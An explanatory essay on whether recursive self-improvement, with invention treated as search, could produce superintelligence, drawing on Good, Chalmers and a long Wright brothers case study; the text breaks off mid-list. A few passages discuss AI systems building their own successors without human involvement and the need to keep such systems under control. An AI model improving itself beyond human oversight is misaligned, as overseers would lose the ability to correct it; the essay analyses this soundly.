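# Recursive self-improvement of software and invention as search: could the one, through the other, produce superintelligence?

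## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it, or its successor, better at finding further improvements. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this process could produce superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. One version of the argument treats invention as a search through possible designs. People can write programs that search, and an AI system is itself an invention, so a program that searches well enough could invent a better version of itself, which could then invent a better one again.

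A further question is whether software could do this alone. Software-only improvement means gains from better algorithms, training methods, data and code while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. The answer matters mainly because it affects how much warning anyone would get. A company that wants more chips has to order, house and power them, and a new chip factory takes years to build, where governments and competitors can see it. A better algorithm can run the same day on machines the company already owns. If software gains are enough, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had built anything that outsiders could count. The answer also matters for control. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that the methods people use to secure, monitor and shape AI systems become much more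 important once those systems can fully build their own successors.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which improvement feeds on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating and leave human ability far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the passage, including that proviso and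 Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build such a machine before 2000.

An earlier essay has more of the mechanism in it. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense one could then build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". The word "larger" matters here, because it puts hardware inside the loop. Good was not arguing that software would be enough. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work, though he thought it odds-on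 that no ceiling existed. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument as a chain of premises. They are that there will be human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that AI of far greater than human intelligence will follow soon after that. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or people actively preventing it. The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

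Good begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task, which by definition includes designing machines. He leaves open the harder question of how to build it. Chalmers points out that the process could start with a system far less intelligent than a human, so long as it could improve itself or design a better successor, although he did not think it obvious that any such system would exist. Treating invention as search is an attempt to describe such a system. If invention is search, a program without exceptional intelligence might still be able to start the process, much as evolution produced human brains without foresight.

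### What search is

Search means generating candidates from a space of possibilities, evaluating them, and using the results to choose what to try next. For example, a delivery van might have to leave a depot, visit ten villages and return. A candidate is an order in which to visit the villages. There are 3,628,800 orders, but half of them are the other half in reverse, so the search space is the set of 1,814,400 different routes.

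A program needs a generator, which proposes candidate routes, and an evaluator, which scores them. The generator might reverse one stretch of the current route, and the evaluator then adds up the miles. If the new route is shorter, the program keeps it; otherwise it goes back to the old one. A heuristic is a rule that directs search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success, such as first trying reversals that remove a place where the route crosses itself. With these parts, a program will usually find a decent route within a few hundred trials, after checking a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

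The program may not find the best route, because it stops when no single reversal shortens the route, and a much shorter one may lie several changes away. Some good plans are also outside the space it searches. The driver could leave two parcels in one village for a neighbour to carry on to the next, but no ordering of ten villages expresses that plan. To find it, someone has to change what counts as a candidate. Most inventions are also harder to score than a route, which takes only a map and some addition. A new medicine, for example, needs a trial.

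### The five premises

With search defined, the argument runs:

1. Invention is search. People who invent things generate possible designs, evaluate them and use the results to decide what to try next, whether or not they would describe their work that way.
2. Programs can carry out this search, including the part that yields new concepts rather than new arrangements of old ones.
3. AI systems are inventions, so a program that searches for inventions can search for better AI systems, better searchers among them.
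4. Each gain makes the next one easier to find, by enough to sustain acceleration.
5. Software gains suffice. The process can go all the way with hardware fixed.

The conclusion is that if somebody builds such a program and lets it run, software-only improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion and so to superintelligence. Like Chalmers's version, this holds only if nobody stops the process and no disaster interrupts it. The conclusion does not specify a date.

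### Ordinary and recursive self-improvement

Plenty of software improves itself without any prospect of an intelligence explosion. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Its owner can feed it its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The program now applies the same techniques faster, without having gained any new ones.

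A more impressive case is AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned without human games, by playing itself millions of times, and within days could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. It illustrates the ordinary kind of self-improvement better than it illustrates Good's idea, though Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses it to make that idea seem less far-fetched. The player changed enormously, but the learning procedure stayed as DeepMind's researchers had written it, and a stronger Go player is no better at writing learning procedures. Yampolskiy reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this non-recursive optimisation, meaning that one component optimises and a different one benefits.

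In recursive self-improvement, the system also "gets better at getting better", as Yampolskiy puts it. He says that buying more memory would not qualify, but engineering a faster type of memory would. He also supposes that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns altogether. Including this in the definition seems a mistake, because it settles premise 4 by choice of words. A system can get better at improving itself even as each step gets harder than the last.

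Current usage is looser. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied "recursive self-improvement" to models that keep learning after their training ends. Such a model may learn many facts and skills from its users without getting better at designing AI. Later in 2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, many observers replied that recursive self-improvement was still a long way off, because AI agents were carrying out requests from human engineers, who organised the work and judged the results.

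The "self" in self-improvement can be a single program or a whole research organisation. In the older picture, one program rewrites its own code, which Yampolskiy calls direct self-improvement. He uses "indirect" for loops that include human scientists or several AI systems working together. AI companies now describe something closer to a research organisation, in which many agents write code, run experiments and train a new model that then takes over their jobs, without any agent having to edit itself. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given March 2028 as the target for a "true automated AI researcher". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that each version of Claude could come to be built by the one before it without human involvement. Scientific American quotes Clark's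 October 2025 description of the stage already reached as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

The kind of self involved makes little difference to the argument. Good expected machines to communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be "a matter of definition", and premise 4 requires only that improvements feed back into whatever finds them. The difference is large in practice, because a research organisation uses computing power for experiments and depends on its human staff for as long as they choose the goals.

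### Fast progress and superintelligence

Progress could become very fast without any system becoming superintelligent. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality running at much higher speed, from a strong kind that would involve more than speed. He doubts that a dog's mind, run for a thousand years, would produce a single human insight.

Chalmers similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. Suppose human-level AI designers run on the processors they design, and processor speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. These intervals add up to four years, so without physical limits, speed would double infinitely many times within four years, even if the designers never became more intelligent. This loop also works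 entirely through hardware improvements.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a less exotic case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, even if there is no software feedback loop, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly.

Premise 4 covers only the ability to find improvements to AI, while superintelligence requires ability in nearly every field. Chalmers looks for a capacity that amplifies itself, perhaps programming ability, and then asks which other capacities rise with it. An AI system could keep getting better at writing AI software while its political or medical judgement hardly improved. Chalmers replies that a system that lacks some ability may still be good at building systems that have it. This is plausible for abilities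 that someone knows how to test, but less clearly so for others.

How far the improvement must go depends on the definition of superintelligence. Scientific American defines it as exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Chalmers defines it as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A process that levelled off could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

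### What survives if a premise fails

Invention may not be search, or may be only partly search, because much of it may consist in noticing what is worth wanting or in skills that nobody can set out as candidates and tests. In that case, AI would still be an excellent tool for problems that people had expressed as candidates and tests. Good's argument would also survive, since it requires a machine that designs better than people do, by whatever method. But we would lose the reason for thinking that a machine that can only search could come to design that well.

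Perhaps programs can search but cannot come up with new concepts. People would then supply the concepts, and machines would quickly work out each one until the next was needed. AI would advance faster than it does with human labour alone, but its pace would still depend on human insight. This is compatible with the future that Anthropic considers most likely, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, in which AI-aided engineering keeps accelerating and humans stay in control of model research.

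Nobody disputes that AI systems are inventions, but premise 3's step from inventing well to inventing inventors well is doubtful. Chalmers grants that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. The evaluator is a separate difficulty, because testing a new training method may require training a model with it. If the step fails, AI could still produce medicines and materials very quickly while AI itself advanced at the pace of its human developers. The compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe does not depend on the self-improvement loop.

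Sceptics have mostly disputed the claim that gains compound. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers describes how compounding might fail: a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep rising forever but never exceed its starting level by more than about 21%. Gains could shrink and still be larger than these, however, and a limited number of large steps would reach superintelligence. The failure of premise 4 would therefore rule out an explosion but leave open how high the plateau is.

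If only premise 5 is false, the explosion may still happen, by a route closer to the one Good had in mind. AI systems would have to design better chips, and someone would have to manufacture them and find the electricity to run them. Vinge likewise thought that most paths to greater-than-human intelligence depended on better hardware. The pace would then depend partly on how quickly construction and experiments could be done, and governments and competitors could watch the factories and power stations involved.

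## Invention as a search through possible designs

If the first premise is right and invention is search, someone who studies inventors closely should be able to list the options they choose from, the rules that guide their choices and the tests they apply to the results. Psychologists and engineers have tried to do this for many inventions. One of the most detailed attempts is about the airplane, because dozens of people worked on the same problem and left records of their failures and successes.

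### From puzzles to inventions

This view of invention grew out of research on puzzles. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, asked people to think aloud while they solved problems in logic and arithmetic, and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) they described the solver as moving through a problem space, the set of all states that the permitted moves can reach. That space is usually much too large to examine in full, so people use heuristics, such as choosing a move that reduces the difference between the present state and the goal.

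Simon thought scientists worked in the same way, and he and his colleagues wrote programs to show how. One, BACON, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one fell as the other rose, it tried multiplying them. Suppose the table holds each planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to orbit it, P. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Johannes Kepler published this law in 1619.

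In his review *Computerized Creativity*, the philosopher Paul Thagard praised the group's 1987 book for showing how fruitful a computational approach to discovery could be. But the programmers had given BACON the right two columns of data, which Kepler had to pick out of everything he knew about the planets.

An inventor searches through possible devices, testing mainly whether they work. In 1989 the psychologists Robert Weber and David Perkins published a set of heuristics for inventing. *Creative Heuristics* (Deckert, 2017) lists all thirteen. An inventor begins by representing an existing thing as a "frame", a list of slots with values. A screwdriver, for instance, might have slots for its handle, shaft and tip. One heuristic is to turn a fixed value into a variable. Applying this to the tip gives a screwdriver with interchangeable bits.

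Other heuristics work on several inventions together. The best known is "join", which combines two tools into one. The psychologist Gary Bradshaw (2005), in *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of joining an awl and a scraper to make a pointed knife. Joining the knife to a screwdriver, scissors, a corkscrew and a saw then makes a Swiss army knife. Weber and Perkins restrict join to objects with related functions, which rules out combinations such as a can opener attached to a computer monitor. A thousand tools make 499,500 possible pairs, but only 5,000 remain if each tool has a related function to just ten others. Bradshaw calls join a weak method, though still far more powerful than combining things at random.

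The historian George Basalla argued that some inventions arise when people produce random variations on what already exists and society keeps the ones it likes. One of his examples is the paper clip, which American inventors patented in many shapes around 1900. Bradshaw replied that all of these clips were nearly flat and looped over themselves to pinch a stack of paper. Random bends in a wire would mostly produce three-dimensional tangles that held nothing. So even these inventors seem to have been choosing among shapes that had some chance of working.

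### Principles taken from patents

The Soviet inventor Genrikh Altshuller collected heuristics on a larger scale. According to Deckert, he analysed about 40,000 patents to find out how their inventors had solved technical problems. His method is known as TRIZ, from the Russian for "theory of inventive problem solving". An engineer using it identifies a contradiction in the problem, such as the need for a car to be fast but use little fuel, and then looks for a way round it among forty standard principles. A portable radio's aerial, for example, has to be long in use and short when packed away. A telescopic aerial meets both needs by applying the principle of nesting one object inside another.

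The patents are weak evidence that the method works. They show that the principles fit many past solutions, but failed attempts rarely become patents, so they don't show how often engineers applied a principle and failed. A proper test would be to give the principles to some engineers and not to others, set both groups the same kind of unsolved problems, and compare what they built. Few methods for producing ideas have been rigorously tested.

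A related method, Design Heuristics, gives designers a set of prompts that researchers drew from existing designs. *Teaching design innovation skills* (Daly, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that design students, from beginners to seniors, found the prompts an easy and productive way to come up with innovative ideas. This classroom evidence suggests that heuristics taken from old designs can help people generate new candidates, but it doesn't show whether more of those candidates would work. The airplane is a better case for studying that question because its failures are on record.

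### Thirteen million gliders

*The Invention of the Airplane* (Bradshaw and Lienert, 1991) lists the longest flights of 85 gliders and powered craft from 1809 to 1909. For most of that century hardly anyone made progress. Inventors other than Wilbur and Orville Wright had tested 39 craft by 1906, and only four had flown further than 300 feet. In *The Tale of the Airplane*, Bradshaw describes the other inventors' trend between 1890 and 1905 as essentially flat, and a new craft often flew worse than the one it replaced. The Wrights' first glider, in 1900, went about 400 feet with helpers running alongside to steady it, and by 1905 the brothers were flying 24 miles. A patent published the details of their control system in 1906, and by 1909 several other inventors had caught up.

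Most of the usual explanations for the Wrights' success apply to their rivals too. Other inventors also worked in teams, had little money, built light structures well or practised on gliders before adding an engine. The Wrights did pay unusual attention to controlling the craft in the air, but Bradshaw and Lienert point out that the brothers had worked out most of the control system by 1899 and still had years of other problems to solve. Bradshaw and Lienert instead attribute the brothers' success to searching a different space.

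To build a glider, an inventor had to decide on at least nine features. The table gives the options that early experimenters explored, as Bradshaw and Lienert counted them.

| Feature | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wings | 1 to 80 | 80 |
| Wing configuration | monoplane, biplane, triplane | 3 |
| Wing placement | stacked, tandem, staggered | 3 |
| Wing angle | sloping down, flat, sloping up | 3 |
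| Camber (curvature) | 1/20 to 1/6 | 5 |
| Wingspan | 6 to 104 feet | 20 |
| Chord (width from front to back) | 3 to 10 feet | 5 |
| Wing shape | bird-like, bat-like, insect-like, rectangular | 4 |
| Tail placement | front, middle, rear | 3 |

If every option can go with every other, there are 80 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 12,960,000 possible designs. Building and flying them all, at one a day, would take more than 35,000 years. The total is rough, because it includes some impossible designs, such as a triplane with one wing, and dividing the range of wingspans more finely would change it. It also leaves out engines and propellers. Bradshaw later added propellers, controls and a few more wings to the list and put the number in the billions.

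Bradshaw found in the historical record that inventors used four heuristics rather than trying designs blindly. They imitated flying animals or copied each other's craft, then revised the design by adding more of something or making small changes. The English inventor Horatio Phillips followed "more is better" as far as a craft with about 196 lifting surfaces, not realising that turbulence from the front ones would spoil the airflow over those behind.

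After each trial the inventor would keep what seemed to help and change what did not. This is hill-climbing, the same method as replacing a delivery route only when a new one is shorter. It works when the searcher can tell from the score which changes were improvements, and an inventor could rarely tell that from a test flight. If a glider came down after 80 feet, the inventor could not tell from the distance whether it had too little lift, too much drag or the wrong balance, whether the pilot had made a mistake, or whether the wind had dropped.

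In 1896 the engineer Octave Chanute tried to speed up the search by using a glider whose six pairs of wings he could move around the body. He began with all six pairs at the front, which made it top-heavy, and tried other arrangements until he settled on five in front and one behind. That version flew 82 feet, and it flew 188 feet after he added an umbrella-like surface above the wings. Chanute could test many designs with a single craft, but he still learned from each test only how far the whole glider had flown.

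### Testing one function at a time

The Wrights considered separately each thing a flying machine had to do. Its wings had to produce enough lift, its engine and propellers had to produce enough thrust, and the pilot had to be able to control it. Bradshaw and Lienert call this searching the function space, as opposed to searching the design space of whole craft. In 1899 the brothers used a kite with a five-foot span to test their idea of controlling sideways balance by twisting, or "warping", the wings. With the gliders of 1900 and 1901 they wanted to measure lift, so they mostly tied off the warping controls and flew the craft as unmanned kites.

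The Wright brothers knew how much lift they needed. In Bradshaw's example, an 80-kilo pilot on a 45-kilo glider needs 125 kilos of lift. Their 1901 glider flew nearly as well as any earlier craft, but they were disappointed because its wings produced less lift than they had calculated. An inventor who judged the glider by how far it flew would probably have been delighted and built another like it.

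Instead the Wrights went home to Dayton and built instruments. Lift depends on the density of the air, the area of the wing, the square of the airspeed, and a coefficient for the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. Someone who measures the coefficient on a model a few inches long can therefore calculate the lift of a full-sized wing. According to Bradshaw and Lienert, the Wrights measured the lift and drag of fifty wing shapes in three weeks with their second wind tunnel. In 2005 Bradshaw put the number of shapes somewhere between 80 and 200. The results showed that the published figure for lift was wrong and that long, thin wings worked better than short, broad ones. The glider they built from these measurements in 1902 flew very well.

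Perkins's terms "homing space" and "Klondike space" describe what changed. Deckert explains that a homing space gives the searcher signs of getting closer to the target. In a Klondike space, named after the gold fields, good solutions are rare and scattered, and large areas give no hint of which way to go. Whole gliders formed something like a Klondike space. In the wind tunnel, the Wrights searched only among designs for a wing, and they could compare each wing's lift and drag directly with those of the last, which is much closer to a homing space.

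### When parts can be judged apart

An inventor who could judge each option by itself would need far fewer tests. The nine lists in the table contain 126 options in total (80 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 20 + 5 + 4 + 3), so 126 tests would be enough to find the best option in every list. At one test a day, that would take about four months.

This works only if the best choice for one feature stays the best whatever the inventor chooses for the others, which isn't true of wings. Testing the 20 wingspans and 5 chords separately would take 25 tests. But "long and thin" is a relation between span and chord, so an inventor has to test the two together, which takes 100 tests and raises the total from 126 to 201. If the best span and chord also depend on the number of wings, those three features alone have 8,000 combinations, and the total rises to 8,021. Phillips's craft suggests that the number and placement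 of wings interact as well. If every feature affects every other, the inventor is back to testing all 12,960,000 designs.

The Wrights avoided most of this because they divided the problem by function. Span, chord and camber all affect lift, so the Wrights tested them together on model wings in a wind tunnel. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. An inventor who divides such a system where the interactions are weak can work on each part almost independently.

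Koskela and Kroll (2020), in *Demonstration, extension, and refinement of the re-proposed notion of design abduction*, describe how the Wrights' wing-warping worked on the kite but went wrong in free flight. The wing that the pilot twisted to give more lift also met more resistance, so it slowed and dropped, and the glider turned the wrong way. The brothers discovered this problem only by flying the whole machine. They added a fixed vertical tail, which was not enough, and then made it a steerable rudder connected to the wires that warped the wings. Bradshaw and Lienert's claim that the warping solution went into every later Wright craft without significant change may be true of the warping itself, but it leaves out the rudder that the warping needed.

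### Six principles, and AI as an invention

Bradshaw drew six principles from the case for making a search shorter:

1. Identify the functions that the invention has to perform.
2. Specify how well it has to perform each one.
3. Develop subsystems that meet these requirements.
4. Test each subsystem apart from the rest.
5. Concentrate on the subsystems that fall short.
6. Use theory to extend the results to cases nobody has tested.

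Bradshaw then applied these ideas to artificial intelligence, arguing that people invent AI systems rather than discover them. Designers choose how a system represents knowledge, reasons, learns and copes with noisy data, and the number of possible designs multiplies with these choices, as it does with choices of wings and tails. Bradshaw imagines a researcher whose new system, which includes a new technique for handling noise, beats an established one by 2% at classifying credit-card transactions. The technique might improve performance by 25% while weaknesses elsewhere in the system reduce it by 23%. In that case, the researcher should add the technique to the older system and discard the rest of the new one. The overall score, like the length of a test flight, does not show how much each part contributes.

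A program that searches for better AI systems would face the same difficulty, since a benchmark score for a whole model doesn't show which of its parts were responsible for it. Researchers often remove one component at a time and retest, which helps as long as the components do not interact much.

Bradshaw warned against pushing the comparison too far. Programmers usually build software out of separate functions and can check whether each one does its job, which airplane inventors could not do. (Neural networks have since reduced that advantage, because training adjusts all of a network's internal numbers together and nobody can simply read off what each one is for.) He also thought the Wrights had it easier in some ways. Everyone knew that an airplane should fly far, fast and with a heavy load, whereas AI had no such simple goal. He also doubted that AI researchers would ever have a simple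 formula like the one for lift, which let the Wrights predict a large wing's behaviour from a small model.

### Bicycles, birds and propellers

The search account explains less about where the Wrights' ideas came from. In *Flying bicycles* (2005), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that the psychological theories of the day, and the programs based on them, did not cover how the Wrights used analogies or how they used their knowledge to work out what had gone wrong. The Wrights made and sold bicycles, which are unstable and stay upright because the rider steers and leans. Most of their rivals wanted an aircraft that would steady itself, but the Wrights decided that an aircraft could be as unstable as a bicycle if the pilot could control it.

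The Wright brothers' work on the propeller is perhaps the better example. They found that nobody had a theory of propellers, and their rivals had been using flat blades. After arguing about the problem for months, they came to see a propeller blade as a wing that travels in a spiral, with its lift pushing the craft forwards. They could then apply what they had learned about wings to propellers.

Koskela and Kroll describe such steps as abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Peirce. It means reasoning to a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling or, in design, achieve something wanted. They find several types in the Wrights' work, most prominently analogy. Another is transformation, where the designer turns the problem around. A glider needs air moving over its wings, and the Wrights thought it too dangerous to get this by jumping off a hill. They realised that wind could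 provide the movement instead, so they went to Kitty Hawk, where the wind was strong.

According to Koskela and Kroll, the decision to begin with control was also an abduction, but one about the order of work. They call it strategic abduction because the new idea concerns the design process instead of the thing being designed. Here, the design process is the meta level, while wings and propellers belong to the object level. It makes sense to take the hardest problem first because the parts affect each other, and fitting the easy parts around a solution to the hard one usually takes less work than the reverse.

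All this could refute the claim that the Wrights were searching, or it could just describe heuristics that the search account had left out. But Weber and Perkins's thirteen heuristics already include two that the Wrights used: "metaphor", borrowing features from another domain, and "unjoin", taking a complex system apart to find its functional components. The Wrights also tested most ideas as soon as they had them, so the process continued after each new idea, which fits the definition of search. They tested wing-warping, for example, on a bamboo-and-paper model, then on the kite, and then on gliders.

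But if any way of having an idea counts as generating a candidate, as this reply implies, then nearly everyone who has ideas and tries them out is searching, and a programmer can learn very little from the claim about what to build. The heuristic "borrow from another domain" leaves open which domain to borrow from. Some of the Wrights' rivals thought of an airplane as a kind of car, which needed only enough power to drive it into the air. Sir Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent £20,000 on a four-ton steam-powered craft of this sort. In 1894 it rose two feet, broke a guard rail and never flew again. The heuristic that led the Wrights to bicycles could also have led them to cars. They had some feeling for which comparison was worth pursuing, but none of these authors explains it well enough for someone to program it.

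So the objections don't seem to refute the cycle of proposing and testing, but they do seem to show that nobody had specified how the proposals are made. Johnson-Laird's claim was about theories and programs as of 2005. A later program would answer it by finding analogies as useful as the one between wings and propellers, even if it didn't find them the way the Wrights did.

### From a pattern to a procedure

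A pattern can fit past successes without helping anyone produce new ones. Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether a pattern helps, even when the inventors left their own accounts. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that watching buzzards had led him to believe they keep their balance by twisting their wingtips. Orville later said he could not think of anything he and Wilbur had first learned from birds. He said they had worked out the principles and then looked to see whether birds used them.

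As Deckert explains, people who collect heuristics want rules that would be useful to the next inventor. They do not necessarily claim to know what the last inventor was thinking. The evidence for such rules has to come from what happens when people use them.

The Wrights provide some of it themselves. In late 1902 and early 1903 they applied to propellers the method they had used for wings. They knew how much power their engine would have, worked out how well the propeller had to perform, and went back to the wind tunnel to find a suitable shape. They were so sure of the result that, before leaving for Kitty Hawk, they wrote a press release announcing that they had flown. The method thus succeeded a second time, as they had predicted. But the same two people were using the same tunnel, and by their own theory a propeller was a kind of wing.

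The simpler heuristics, such as copying, did less well. The Wrights successfully copied the sturdy biplane structure that Chanute had introduced with Augustus Herring. The French inventor Robert Esnault-Pelterie built what he thought was a perfect copy of a Wright glider, and according to Bradshaw, its failure persuaded Europeans that the Wrights were bluffing. Copying was a reasonable way to generate a candidate design, but neither he nor the Wrights could tell from copying alone whether the design was any good.

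It is also uncertain whether the method explains the Wrights' success. Koskela and Kroll find little agreement among scholars about its causes. Proposed causes include strict engineering, a talent for picturing machines in the mind, learning from prototypes in the absence of theory, and luck. Koskela and Kroll add the brothers' habit of arguing, sometimes until each had converted the other and they had to start again from opposite sides. The Wrights were also not the only ones to divide up the problem. Bradshaw notes that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had worked on gliding before power in the 1890s and had published tables of lift. The airplane is only one case, although the comparison with 39 other craft makes it a much better one than a collection of patents.

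Bradshaw says only that invention "sometimes" proceeds by heuristic search, and his principles apply to even fewer problems. They need functions that people can name and requirements that people can measure, and either may be missing at the start. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* traces how designers dealt with pilots' feeling that some airplanes were easier to fly than others. The aeronautical community took more than a century to turn this vague impression into an objective requirement. Designers could not have searched for the most stable airplane until someone had decided what stability meant and whether it was desirable, and the Wrights had decided it was not.

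The functions came from Sir George Cayley, an Englishman who studied birds. In 1799 he realised that a bird's wings both lift it and drive it forwards, and that a machine could use fixed wings for lift and propellers to drive it forwards. Bradshaw and Lienert acknowledge that the Wrights had the advantage of this division a century later. They suggest that other inventors should identify the functions first and then search for a way to perform each one, but they offer no method for finding the functions. Someone who tried every possible size, shape and speed of flapping wing would not have found Cayley's design, because none of those candidates had a fixed wing and a separate propeller.

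## Whether new concepts can be found by search

Critics of the search account think the most important inventions are all like Cayley's fixed wing, which no search could find until someone changed the space of candidates. A search needs both this space and a measure of success, and the critics think the greatest inventors create both. Before Newton and Leibniz, nobody had a set of possible calculuses to search, or a test that would have picked out the right one. If the critics are right, premise 2 fails, because programs could only rearrange the concepts people gave them.

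### Boden's three kinds of creativity

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) summarises the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a conceptual space, the range of ideas that a style or way of thinking permits. Transformational creativity changes the rules of a way of thinking, so that ideas it excluded become thinkable.

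Geometry has examples of each. Descartes combined it with algebra when he described curves by equations. Geometers in the 1820s were still exploring the space that Euclid had laid out in about 300 BC and finding new facts about triangles. Euclid's fifth postulate is equivalent to the statement that, for any straight line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first. Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently published geometries in which there is more than one. In their geometries, a triangle's angles can add up to 170 degrees. This was a transformation, because such a triangle contradicts Euclid's postulates, so correct reasoning from them could never have produced it.

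The Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri had made the same change a century earlier. In 1733 he tried to prove Euclid right by assuming the alternative and looking for a contradiction. He derived many strange theorems but no real contradiction, and he rejected the results anyway as repugnant to the nature of a straight line. He had reached much of the new geometry without recognising that it was worth keeping.

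Franceschelli and Musolesi think that AI agents built on large language models can combine ideas and explore existing ways of thinking, but cannot yet transform them. A large language model chooses its words and actions by predicting what is likely given what people have written, so in their view it stays within the ways of thinking it has learned. They would accept a new kind of non-Euclidean geometry as evidence against this view. They make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human examples. Companies now routinely train models further by rewarding correct answers, so this exception may cover many of these agents.

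### Loss functions and gradients

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, puts the objection in machine-learning terms in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026). He asks what the loss function, the formula that scores how badly a model is doing, would be for discovering algebra, calculus or evolution. Training follows the gradient of the loss function, the direction in which small changes to the model improve the score fastest, and Klainerman also asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?"

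His argument has three premises. AI systems improve at objectives that people supply. Optimising an objective can produce surprising abilities, but only within a space of possibilities that someone has already defined. Major changes of framework in science do not come from working faster within the old framework. He concludes that AI's achievements, including its proofs of famous conjectures, give no reason to expect new frameworks from it, and that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain where new frameworks would come from.

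The history of general relativity supports him on gradients. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall found that he could remove the discrepancy by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to about 2.00000016. Following a gradient would give much the same answer, since it finds the small adjustment that reduces the error. Einstein's theory of 1915 accounts for Mercury without any such adjustment by replacing the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, an idea that no series of small changes to an exponent could produce.

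But a program that proposes whole equations or theories can jump from one to a very different one, rather than moving in small steps, as long as it can test each one. Without a gradient, it is searching something like a Klondike space, where it gets no sign that it is getting closer. The search therefore takes more computation, but it is still possible. A measure of success also existed before Einstein's theory did. Astronomers already wanted a theory that fitted Mercury's orbit, and his fitted better. Mathematicians before Newton and Leibniz were also already trying to find the slopes of curves and the areas under them.

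Klainerman gives a harder case from his own subject. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions, and his concept of a group of symmetries later transformed algebra. A program that scored ideas by the number of famous questions they settled would have rated Abel's proof highly. It would have given Galois's theory little credit for this question, which Abel had already answered, and most of the theory's value appeared only after other mathematicians had worked with it for decades.

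When the value of a step appears so late, the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley recommends giving up the objective and searching for novelty, so that a candidate scores well by differing from earlier ones. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, explain his view that ambitious objectives are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them often look nothing like the goal. YouTube, for instance, began as a video dating site. Novelty search partly answers Klainerman, since it can run without a measure of final success. But most new things are worthless, and someone still has to pick out the few worth building on. Budd and Scarfe think people do this by taste, which lets them recognise good work they could not have produced on demand. They also think current AI systems need people to supply the constraints that keep a search sensible.

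### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, go further than Klainerman and argue that no computer program could ever match what living things do. Their main example is an engine block. It is part of a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, or a hard corner for cracking coconuts. Psychologists call such opportunities affordances, meaning what an environment offers to a creature with goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

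1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
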